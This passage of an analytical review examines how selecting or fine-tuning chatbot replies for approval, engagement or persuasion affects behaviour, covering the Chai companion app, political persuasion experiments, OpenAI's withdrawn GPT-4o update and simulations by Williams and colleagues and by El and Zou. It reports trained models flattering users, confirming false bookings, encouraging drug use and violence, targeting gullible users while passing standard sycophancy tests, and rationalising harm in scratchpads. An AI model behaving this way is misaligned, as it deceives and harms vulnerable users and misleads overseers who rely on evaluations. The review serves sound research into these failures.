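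Even with best-of-16, judges were more accurate with a single adviser than with none, and human judges gained 18 points. But Khan and colleagues found that language-model judges were less accurate than when the adviser's arguments were selected from fewer samples. They could not measure this decline in human judges, who saw only best-of-16 arguments. It is reasonable to guess that people also become less accurate as $N$ grows, but the study did not test this.

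The evidence on selection is also clearer for single advisers, where the researchers varied $N$ directly, than for debates. The upward trend for debates comes from comparing 20 debaters built from four language models, some using best-of-N and some using a method that revises arguments after criticism. The choice of language model predicted persuasiveness better than anything else, so much of the gain in accuracy may come from more capable debaters rather than from selection.

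A chatbot normally resembles the single adviser, since nobody argues the other side. Its users may also have less protection than these judges had. The system in the experiment marked quotations that it had verified against the story, and Khan and colleagues expect that without such checks a debater could invent a version of events that supported the wrong answer. The traveller with the failed booking has neither an opposing adviser nor a verified copy of the error message. Selection could therefore favour the most convincing false confirmation among the drafts, and nothing in the conversation would show that it was false.

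## What has been seen when replies to real people were selected for engagement or persuasion?

Two research teams have given some people selected replies and others unselected ones, then compared the results. One team selected replies on a commercial companion app to keep users chatting, and the other selected replies in political conversations to change participants' minds. In a third case, OpenAI relied on users' reactions when it decided to release the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, though this did not involve choosing among replies.

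### Engagement on a companion app

On the Chai app, people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind the app used best-of-N on live conversations. The base policy was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made its replies bland. The reward models were versions of the much smaller GPT-2. Each took the recent conversation and a candidate reply as input and estimated the probability that the reply was engaging.

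The labels came mostly from what users did after a reply. In one scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least one more message, or at least two in a stricter version. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user regenerated it. Irvine and colleagues also tried star ratings, but reward models trained on those ratings increased conversation length by less than 10%.

At each turn the app drew four replies and showed the one with the highest score. This is weak selection, with a KL divergence of at most 0.64 nats from the base policy. But the app selected at every turn, so the divergence adds up over a conversation and could reach 6.4 nats after ten turns.

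Selecting replies with a reward model trained on 12 million examples lengthened the average conversation by 51%. In a separate test, Irvine and colleagues followed new users for thirty days and compared selection by each of three reward models against no selection. The table gives relative changes, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, selection with the best reward model would have raised that to about 13%.

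| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Regenerated replies | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Compared with 4 drafts, conversations were 6.9% longer with 8 and 13.6% longer with 16. The company stayed with 4 because more drafts took more computation and made users wait longer, and each added second of delay shortened conversations by about 3%. No single comparison in the paper shows the gains of "up to 70%" claimed in the abstract, although combining the 51% and 13.6% gains would come close.

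Irvine and colleagues did not grade the selected replies for flattery, guilt trips, deception or other manipulation, so the study shows that best-of-4 can change what real users do, but not how. The steady gains up to 16 drafts also could not reveal overoptimisation, because the company measured engagement, the same thing the reward model predicted.

This reward could favour manipulation. Suppose a user types "goodnight". A plain farewell will probably end the conversation, while a draft in which the character says it will be lonely may draw another message. A reward model trained to predict continuation should score the second draft higher, whether the user stays out of interest or out of guilt. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) set out to test whether six companion apps, including Chai, answer goodbyes with manipulative language that prolongs the conversation. The base policy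 may already write such replies, so testing only the app as users normally meet it would not show whether selection makes them more common. That would require running the test on Chai users with and without selection.

In the thirty-day results, the reward model that predicted continuation lengthened conversations most but brought the fewest extra users back, which hints at the problem. Perhaps some of the replies it chose kept people talking without giving them a reason to return. But longer conversations may just have been more tiring. And if the paper's margins of about 4.5 points are standard errors, the difference in retention between this model and the one that predicted regeneration is only about two standard errors.

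The measure of conversation length also leaves out the most worrying conversations. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on Chai had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500. The longest conversations made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages. If selection stretched a conversation from 90 messages to 300, it would drop out of the average and make selection look less effective. Compulsive use could therefore have grown without appearing in the headline figures.

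### Persuasion in political conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, did check the content of the selected replies. Their three studies included 76,977 British adults, most of whom talked with one of 19 language models. The researchers told each model to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

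The researchers trained a reward model by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the system generated 12 replies, or 20 in the last study, and sent the one with the highest score. Persuasion differs from approval, since a reply can change the opinion of someone who dislikes it. The experiment is still the closest available test of what happens when replies are selected for their influence on the listener.

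To separate the effect of selection from that of fine-tuning, the researchers tested four versions each of two Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters: one with neither treatment, one with selection, one with supervised fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, and one with both. They also randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies, and the reward model chose only among replies written under the same strategy. The gain from selection is therefore in addition to any gain from the prompt.

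A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of every factual claim, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. Both columns of the table are in percentage points. The accuracy column gives the change in the share of claims rated more accurate than not.

| Treatment | Models | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 12 replies | Two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
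| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | Two Llama models | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | All models | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that the Llama models moved opinion by 7.3 points on average without selection, so selection increased their effect by about a third. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Selection worked about equally well with and without fine-tuning.

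Fine-tuning on the conversations with the largest opinion shifts may have failed because one person's shift is poor evidence of how persuasive a conversation was. Someone who moves 40 points may have heard an excellent argument, or may have had a weak opinion to begin with. Selecting for large shifts therefore partly selects for persuadable people, and imitating what the model told them teaches it little about persuading others. This noise affects a reward model less because it can average over tens of thousands of conversations. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and a developer with a less noisy measure of persuasion might get more from fine-tuning.

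Compared with a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, the instruction to use facts and evidence increased persuasion about as much as selection did. It also reduced accuracy more than selection did. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. Anyone who can write a system prompt can therefore get most of the gain in persuasion without a reward model. The two methods might also reinforce each other, since Hackenburg and colleagues expect a reward model that selects across strategies to persuade better than one confined to a single strategy.

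Selection did much less for models that their developers had already trained extensively, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. It added 0.63 points to an average effect of 9.8. Most of that came from the study with 20 drafts, while the study with 12 found no gain. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which leaves less variation for the reward model to select from. If so, adding best-of-N to a leading commercial model might change its behaviour less than the Llama results imply, but only if its drafts differ little in what the score rewards.

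#### Was the extra persuasion manipulative?

Selection lowered accuracy by only 2.22 points, but it also added 1.15 claims per conversation. If a model makes six claims in a conversation and 30% are inaccurate (roughly the rate for the smaller Llama model), selection would raise the number of inaccurate claims from about 1.8 to 2.3, an increase of more than a quarter.

The inaccurate claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues think that large amounts of information persuade people, and that models pushed to supply more of it also make more errors.

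That account fits the results for prompts better than those for selection. Across prompts, the researchers estimate that each additional claim is associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the 1.15 claims that selection added would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The estimate may not carry over from prompts to selection, but the reward model probably also gave higher scores to something other than the number of claims. That could have been clearer argument or a better fit with what the participant had just said, or equally a misleading emphasis that no fact-checker would mark as false. The researchers did not classify the selected replies by these features.

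The researchers also tested whether personal information made the models more persuasive. For half of the selected conversations, the reward model received the participant's initial opinion and reasons, along with details such as age, gender and party. Across this and two other forms of personalisation, the average gain was 0.43 points, and no form added more than 1 point. This suggests that targeting adds little to political persuasion on average. The result is weaker evidence about gameable users, because an average can hide larger effects on a small group.

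Later experiments by the same lead author used no reward model to choose among replies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders with commercial models prompted to provide information. The models moved opinion 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did, so selection is evidently not necessary for highly persuasive replies. The advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length.

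In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn almost no penalty for false claims, and it might well favour replies that contain many claims, whether true or false.

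These effects fade. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the later conversations, the effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 2.32 points from selection faded at the same rate, about 0.3 would remain. Many people talk to a chatbot every week, but neither experiment tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

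### Choosing between versions of ChatGPT

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users and, by OpenAI's account, also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, changed the system prompt that Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Users' approval played a part at two stages, the first of which was training, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal described earlier. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published three days before the longer account, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

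Approval then influenced the decision to release. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares groups of users who receive different versions. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results were positive, and so were most of the company's other evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the trial users liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

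According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, the winning version was labeled "HH" internally and did well because users came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. If this account is right, it complicates OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, because people may return often to a chatbot that is bad for them. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but The Decoder does not attribute those cases to this version.

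#### Best-of-N with whole models as candidates

Releasing the version that users like best is a form of best-of-N in which each candidate is an entire model. $N$ is small, perhaps only the new version and the old one, but this doesn't limit the damage as it would if the candidates were replies. Suppose the old version flatters users in 5% of its replies and the new one in 50%. Best-of-2 on the old version's replies could raise the rate to just under 10% at most, while releasing the new version immediately raises it to 50% for every user.

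In the 2025 persuasion study, the March 2025 release of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.50 points more than the August 2024 release, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.53 points lower. Both differences are larger than those from choosing among 12 replies. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute them to OpenAI's later training, but they could not see what that training involved or how OpenAI chose between candidates.

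The effects of selecting among versions can also accumulate. Suppose a company always releases the better-liked of two candidates, and liking and sycophancy have a correlation of 0.3 across candidates. If both are normally distributed, the winner will on average be 0.17 standard deviations more sycophantic than a random candidate. If each new pair starts from the last winner and varies as much as before, sycophancy will rise by about 0.85 standard deviations over five updates, though no single A/B test would look alarming. The 0.3 correlation is invented, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to estimate the real one.

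We cannot tell from the April episode how much of the harm came from training and how much from selection. Training made the model sycophantic, and the A/B test could only accept or reject it. On OpenAI's account, the positive test results decided the release. But the test was a poor independent check on the training, because a model trained partly on thumbs-up data will tend to do well in a test that counts thumbs-up ratings.

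The positive result also doesn't show that users liked the flattery itself. They were judging several changes at once, and may have liked the improved memory or fresher information enough to tolerate the tone. Extra flattery lowered users' ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, and OpenAI withdrew the update partly because of user feedback.

OpenAI could measure the effect of training on approval by training two candidates that differed only in whether the reward included thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, then comparing their sycophancy before any user saw them. It could measure the effect of selection by comparing the sycophancy of the versions that won its A/B tests with the average for all the candidates it had tested. Neither of its accounts gives these figures.

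## Does training on the most approved answers teach a model to manipulate?

The GPT-4o update combined so many changes that nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of its flattery came from training on users' approval. Simulations can isolate that effect. Researchers have a model talk with users played by other models, train it on the conversations those users liked best, and compare its behaviour before and after. Williams and colleagues did this over several rounds with simulated users instructed to reward harmful replies, and a well-behaved model came to encourage drug use and invent bookings. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a single round of much weaker selection, with users who had no such instructions. In its main experiment, most of the measured harms became more common, but by about 3 percentage points at most.

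### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues built four settings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations on 28 topics, and no run used the same one twice. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already been safety-trained. A second copy of that model predicted how the user would rate each reply from 1 to 10. In the advice setting, GPT-4o-mini predicted the ratings instead, because Llama's predictions were not realistic enough.

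| Setting | The user's situation | What the simulated user rewards | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants to do something harmful, such as gamble or take drugs | Support for doing it | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Replies that mention no error | To confirm false bookings, discourage the trip or change the subject |
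| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | Replies in a conversation where trying it went well | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a charged question that reveals a political leaning | Agreement with that leaning | To agree with even extreme views |

Williams and colleagues wrote these preferences into the prompts. In the therapy setting, for example, they told the rating model that a user with a spending problem "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". In the booking setting, they told the chatbot in its instructions that users cannot see error messages and will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful step always had a good experience.

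The experiment therefore assumes that some users reward harm, and tests whether a model learns to detect and exploit this during training. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that at least a small minority of real users probably gives such feedback. It therefore matters a great deal what happens when these users are rare.

### Learning from the top sixteenth

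In each round, the chatbot held one conversation from each of a new set of openings, replying once or twice. The researchers then made one training pass with KTO, using the top sixteenth of conversations by rating as good examples and the bottom sixteenth as bad ones, and leaving out the rest. The updated model then produced the next round's conversations. Training continued until the ratings levelled off, and the researchers evaluated the version with the highest ratings, because a developer would probably choose that one.

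Williams and colleagues based their early expert-iteration runs on a description by Denison and colleagues, and trained only on the top conversations. They give no figures for the similar but slower and less reliable results mentioned earlier, and do not say which settings they tried. Neither expert iteration nor KTO is a policy-gradient method.

The chatbot held only one conversation from each opening, so each reply competed with replies to other users instead of alternative replies to the same user. A conversation could therefore reach the top sixteenth because the reply was unusually pleasing or because the user was easily pleased.

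In principle, training on the winners can still teach the model what each kind of user likes. Let $s(x,y)$ be the rating that user $x$ gives reply $y$, and let $c$ be the cut-off for the top sixteenth. If fine-tuning copied the surviving conversations exactly, the new model would answer user $x$ with

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[s(x,y) \ge c]}{\Pr\big(s(x,y') \ge c \mid x\big)}.$$

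The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the reply clears the cut-off and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the share of the old model's replies to that user that clear it. Someone who rates every reply above the cut-off supplies many training examples, but the model's replies to that person stay the same. The model's replies change only for users who rate some replies above the cut-off and others below it.

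The formula is undefined for users whose ratings all fall below the cut-off, because none of their conversations are winners. Suppose trusting users rate encouragement 9 and sound advice 5, while independent users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 2. If the model encourages trusting users in more than a sixteenth of all conversations, the cut-off rises above 8 and every winner is an example of encouragement. Fine-tuning on winners alone could then spread encouragement to independent users, because the winners include no sound advice. KTO also trains on the bottom sixteenth, which would include any conversations where an independent user received encouragement and rated it 2, and these may help the model learn whom not to manipulate.

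This problem disappears when few users are gameable. If they make up 2% of the population, they can fill at most a third of the top sixteenth, so other users must fill the rest. Williams and colleagues do not say whether they tried expert iteration on mixed populations, so their evidence that training can target particular users comes from KTO.

### How the chatbot changed

Before training, the Llama model behaved well except in some conversations in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction asked for approval to take medication from work and sell it. The trained model called this a temporary loan and advised her to keep a close eye on the inventory. In the advice setting, it told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of anti-rejection medication would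 make little difference. In the political setting, it praised the use of violence.

Williams and colleagues were surprised that this happened so quickly, since KTO relied on random sampling to find better-rated replies and the safety training worked against the replies that users rated highest. But repeated selection can make a rare behaviour common quickly, even without a sophisticated optimiser. If each round trained the model to reproduce exactly the top-rated sixteenth of its replies, harmful replies that always got the top ratings would go from one in 1,000 to 100% in three rounds. KTO does not copy the top-rated replies exactly, so this is only a rough guide.

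Google's Gemma-2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful, although the researchers spent less effort tuning their training. In three of the four settings, the Llama chatbot trained on ratings from a copy of itself, so it might have exploited some quirk that the two shared. The Gemma results make this explanation less likely, because Gemma has no such advantage with a Llama rater.

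The behaviour also spread beyond the training conversations. A model trained only in the advice setting consistently lied about bookings. A company that trains on approved replies to one kind of question may therefore change the model's answers to questions that no user has rated. Best-of-N cannot cause this kind of spread because it leaves the weights unchanged.

#### Did the chatbot intend to manipulate?

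To look for signs of intent, Williams and colleagues gave one of the therapy models a hidden scratchpad to reason in before replying, which it had not had in training. In its reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, even when the researchers made that very hard to argue. In one test, the user's notes stated that thousands of doctors were certain he would die if he took methamphetamine. Most of the model's answers still recommended the drug, and in one scratchpad the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

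Williams and colleagues call this pattern "RL-induced motivated reasoning". The model rarely wrote openly about exploiting the user's weaknesses. Some scratchpads contain plans to influence the user, as the definition of intent given earlier requires, but they are weak evidence of intent, much weaker than the evidence that the model's behaviour changed. The model was prompted to keep questioning its motives until it reached their root, which may have encouraged it to invent some. Written reasoning also does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

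### Finding the gameable 2%

In the main experiments, every user rewarded harm. Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others in the therapy setting. The prompts described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent people who wanted sound advice. The chatbot could read these traits in a memory of earlier conversations.

The model learned to encourage gameable users and to advise the others properly, even when only 2% of users were gameable. The harm to gameable users hardly depended on how many there were. In one example, a chef named Mateo had shouted at his staff and his wife. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised him for admitting the problem and offered to help him understand it. When the notes described him as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that he should assert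 his dominance.

The notes made the two groups easy to tell apart, so the researchers tried other clues, this time with half of the users gameable:

- **A clear first message.** With no notes but an opening message that made the user's type fairly obvious, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than before.
- **An ambiguous first message.** When the opening made the user's type hard to judge, the model struggled in one-turn conversations but had no trouble with two turns.
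- **Identical openings.** The model could learn a user's type only from how the conversation developed. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others.
- **Favourite colours.** Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this arbitrary clue faster than it had learned from the word "gullible", which may have made it more careful at first.

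The experiment with identical openings suggests a limit on targeting. Suppose a harmful reply raises the rating by $a$ if the user is gameable and lowers it by $b$ if not. If the model's best estimate is that the user is gameable with probability $q$, the harmful reply raises the expected rating only when

$$q\,a > (1-q)\,b.$$

With half the users gameable and the error rates above, 79% of the people who received harmful replies were gameable. If only 2% of users were gameable and the clues were no better, that share would be about 7%. Harmful replies would then increase approval on average only if $a$ was at least 13 times $b$. Otherwise, training should make the model more cautious. The result at 2% therefore depends on the clear description in the notes, and the researchers did not test weaker clues with so few gameable users.

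The conference version of the paper reflects this uncertainty. An earlier version said that a model "will learn" to target gameable users even when they make up only 2% of users. In the conference version, Williams and colleagues say that it "can learn" to do so, and add that targeting depends partly on how easily the model can identify them.

In a forum post about the work, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of gameable users in the training data matters more than their share, just as a model can learn about Paris even though little of its training text mentions the city. This seems right when conversations contain good clues about which users are gameable. A service that collects ratings from ten million conversations would have 1,000 from gameable users even if they made up only one in 10,000 users. But more data can teach a model only what each kind of user rewards and which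 clues go with each kind, so the model still has to guess when a conversation contains no good clue.

#### Why ordinary tests missed it

A model that harms only a few people may look safe in ordinary tests. Williams and colleagues tested the trained models with the answer and feedback sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues, and with a standard test of toxic language. Higher scores on these tests are worse.

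| Therapy model | Answer sycophancy | Feedback sycophancy | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| All users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2% of users gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All users gameable, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as the untrained one, probably because the test questions did not describe the user as gullible. Williams and colleagues guess that adding such a description to every test question would raise the scores considerably, which would be easy to check.

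For the last row, the researchers mixed standard safety examples from HH-RLHF into each round of training. The model scored better on these benchmarks than it had before any training, but it behaved about as harmfully with gameable users as the model trained without them. The harm fell only slightly in some settings, even when most of the training examples were safety data. A developer who relied on the benchmarks would have concluded that the extra training had worked.

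### Is the effect "method-agnostic"?

Williams and colleagues argue that any method of optimising flawed feedback will produce manipulation, and their experiments show that harmful behaviour can emerge without policy-gradient training. The earlier calculations partly support their view, because both best-of-N and ideal reinforcement learning amplify whatever is overrepresented among highly rated replies.

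The claim that the training method makes no difference has less support. The only comparison is between KTO and the early expert-iteration runs, and there are no figures for those runs. Both methods trained on top-ranked conversations, so agreement between them is weak evidence about PPO or GRPO. And if expert iteration converged less reliably, the choice of method evidently affects whether a model reaches the harmful behaviour in a given number of rounds.

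Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, where they expected manipulation to be at least as rewarding. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with conversations of one or two turns. They conclude that their method was too weak an optimiser for long conversations. That is reasonable, but it means that flawed feedback alone was not enough to increase harmful behaviour much.

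KTO may also be able to move a model further from its original behavior than expert iteration can. A model that exactly imitates the winning replies can only produce replies that the old model could have written. KTO also lowers the probability of the losing replies, and some of that probability may shift to replies more extreme than any winner. In runs with filtered training data, models became more harmful than the conversations they had trained on, but those runs all used KTO. Nobody has reported whether fine-tuning on winners alone has the same effect.

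A weaker version of the claim seems right. The feedback determines which behaviours are rewarded, while the method affects how quickly a model finds them, how far it takes them, and perhaps how precisely it targets them. Williams and colleagues may mean little more than this, since they also expect stronger optimisers to make manipulation more effective.

### One round of choosing between two messages

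El and Zou used plain rejection fine-tuning, which makes their experiment a more direct test of selection. They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks: writing a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a candidate's biography, and a social media post from a news article. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

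For each of 1,024 sources per task, the model wrote two messages, each preceded by some private reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people, each with a short biography. (Some were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.) Each persona chose the product, candidate or post it preferred. The researchers kept the majority's choice, discarded the other message, and trained for one pass on the 1,024 winners and their reasoning. If $a$ is the source and $m_y$ the winning message with its reasoning, training minimised

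$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(m_y \mid a)\big],$$

which is ordinary supervised learning.

A second method, which El and Zou call text feedback, also trained the model to predict what each persona thought of the two messages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TFB}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{RFT}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{20} \log \pi_\theta(t_i \mid a, m_1, m_2)\Big].$$

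Here $t_i$ is the written opinion of persona $i$, and $\lambda$, the weight of the extra task, was 1. The idea was that a model might learn more from an explanation than from a choice alone.

Rejection fine-tuning made the messages somewhat more popular. In head-to-head contests on new sources, the trained Llama beat its original version 56.3% of the time in sales, 54.2% in elections and 52.8% on social media. The trained Qwen beat its original 50.1%, 52.4% and 55.4% of the time, respectively. If all the personas agreed on which message was better, a model that exactly copied the better of two messages could win up to two-thirds of the time. The trained models fell well short of that, either because the personas disagreed or because one pass of training did not reproduce the winners.

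El and Zou then had GPT-4o check the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages it flagged before and after rejection fine-tuning.

| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% | 30.01% | 23.02% | 24.45% |
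| Unsupported numbers in speeches | 5.70% | 6.97% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69% | 0.98% | 1.24% |
| Unsupported numbers in posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 7.78% | 6.64% |

El and Zou call the unsupported numbers disinformation, although the check only tested whether a message contained figures that were not in its source. One post, for example, gave a death toll of 80 where the article said at least 78. The populism check tested for charged phrases such as "take back", which need not be deceptive.

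Nine of the ten rates rose, but most of the changes are small. Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose by 57%, but GPT-4o flagged only about 15 pitches in 1,024 instead of 9. By a rough test, that difference could easily be chance, and only the rise in unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts, from about 17 to 41, is clearly larger than sampling error. The consistent direction is more convincing than any single figure, though the ten rates are not independent, since two come from the same speeches.

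The clearest rise, from 1.66% to 3.97% in the trained Qwen model, is slightly larger than selection alone should produce. Choosing the better of two messages can at most double a behaviour's frequency, which here would give about 3.3%. The excess is within sampling error. If it is real, fine-tuning must have generalised from the winning messages, perhaps by making the model favour figures of all kinds.

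#### Gains and harms in the abstract

The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* makes the results look more dramatic, partly because it combines figures from different models and methods. The 6.3% increase in sales comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, but the accompanying 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing comes from Llama with text feedback. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's misrepresentation by only 5.7%. The 4.9% gain in votes comes from Llama with text feedback, while the accompanying rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in votes. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback.

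The abstract also reports gains and harms in different units. The gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate, while the harms are relative changes from rates that were often very low. The largest relative change, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is an increase from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts.

Gains and harms from the same run do not always go together. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57% although its pitches became no more popular. Llama's posts became more popular while their rate of unsupported numbers fell. El and Zou report a strong correlation between success and harm in eight of ten combinations of model and harm, but each correlation can have at most three points, one for the original model and one for each training method.

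Deception also cannot explain most of the gain in sales. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 0.13 percentage points. Even if those extra pitches had won every contest instead of half, they would have added less than 0.1 points to the 6.3-point gain. The model must have become more persuasive mainly in other ways, and the slight rise in misrepresentation was a side effect. This is less alarming than the title suggests, because a developer might be able to remove the misrepresentation and keep nearly all of the gain.

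#### Other audiences

El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in an urban or rural area. Rejection fine-tuning again made the messages more popular, and its average gain in sales roughly doubled, but only five of the ten harm rates rose. Misrepresentation and populism increased in both models. Populist language in Qwen's speeches rose by more than 5 percentage points, a larger change than any with the original audience. Unsafe encouragement and unsupported numbers in posts fell in both models, while unsupported numbers in speeches fell for Qwen and rose slightly for Llama. The harm therefore depends on the audience as well as on the strength of the competition.

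Text feedback, which told the models why an audience liked a message, produced slightly larger gains on average than rejection fine-tuning with the original audience. It was not clearly more harmful, as harms rose by about one percentage point on average under either method. Text feedback nearly tripled the rate of unsupported numbers in Qwen's posts but reduced the rate in Llama's posts further, from 7.78% to 5.53%.

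Real people have judged only one of these models. El and Zou asked 38 participants to compare pairs of sales pitches for 49 products, with one pitch in each pair written by the original Llama model and the other by the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. El and Zou calculate a p-value of about 0.00016 by treating all the choices as independent. Each person made about 24 of them, so the p-value somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence.

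The result suggests that simulated customers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch sells better. It does not show that people reward misrepresentation, because the test did not compare honest pitches with misleading ones. Participants also saw only the two pitches, so they could not check either against the original product description. The test also did not include the model trained by rejection fine-tuning alone.

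### Why one experiment found so much more harm

Williams and colleagues applied much stronger selection pressure than El and Zou. El and Zou chose the better of two messages once, which can move a model at most 0.19 nats from where it started. Williams and colleagues kept the top sixteenth of conversations, which amounts to 2.77 nats per round, and repeated this until the ratings levelled off.

If training copied the winners exactly, four rounds of El and Zou's procedure would equal best-of-16. If pitches containing misrepresentation also always won, Qwen's misrepresentation rate could rise from 0.91% to as much as 13.6%. The actual change would depend on how strongly the audience favours such pitches, which can be estimated only roughly from a single round with so few examples.

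But the experiments also differed in their users and training methods. The gameable users in the therapy setting had instructions to reward encouragement, whereas Dorothy chose the product she would buy. KTO also trained on losing conversations, which El and Zou discarded. Neither team kept the users and training method fixed while varying only the fraction kept and the number of rounds, so we can't tell from their results how much of the gap comes from stronger selection.

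Both teams also relied on other models to identify harm. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score most of the conversations and counted those above the midpoint of its scale as harmful. On milder topics, such as overeating, it rated encouragement as harmful only if it could see that the user was gullible. That is defensible, but it exaggerates the difference in how the chatbot treated gameable and other users. The researchers estimate that the measured rate of harm could not exceed about 85% without this information, so the bias is probably small compared with the changes they found.

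Grader error matters more for El and Zou, whose changes were often smaller than a percentage point. They checked 20 messages by hand for each type of harm and agreed with GPT-4o on 16 for unsafe encouragement and 18 for each of the others. That is good agreement, but it cannot validate a rate near 1%. If the grader wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 200, false alarms would make up more than half of Qwen's original 0.91% deception rate. A change in style that caused a few more false alarms could then look like an increase in deception.

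Real users would differ from both sets of simulated ones. El and Zou point out that people can use outside knowledge and penalise invented claims, which might reduce the harm. But an instructed rater has a fixed preference, while a person who talks to a chatbot every day may come to depend on its approval and reward it more. Williams and colleagues did not train on real users' feedback because of the cost and the ethical problems of exposing people to such models.

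## Does policy-gradient training find strategies that selection does not?

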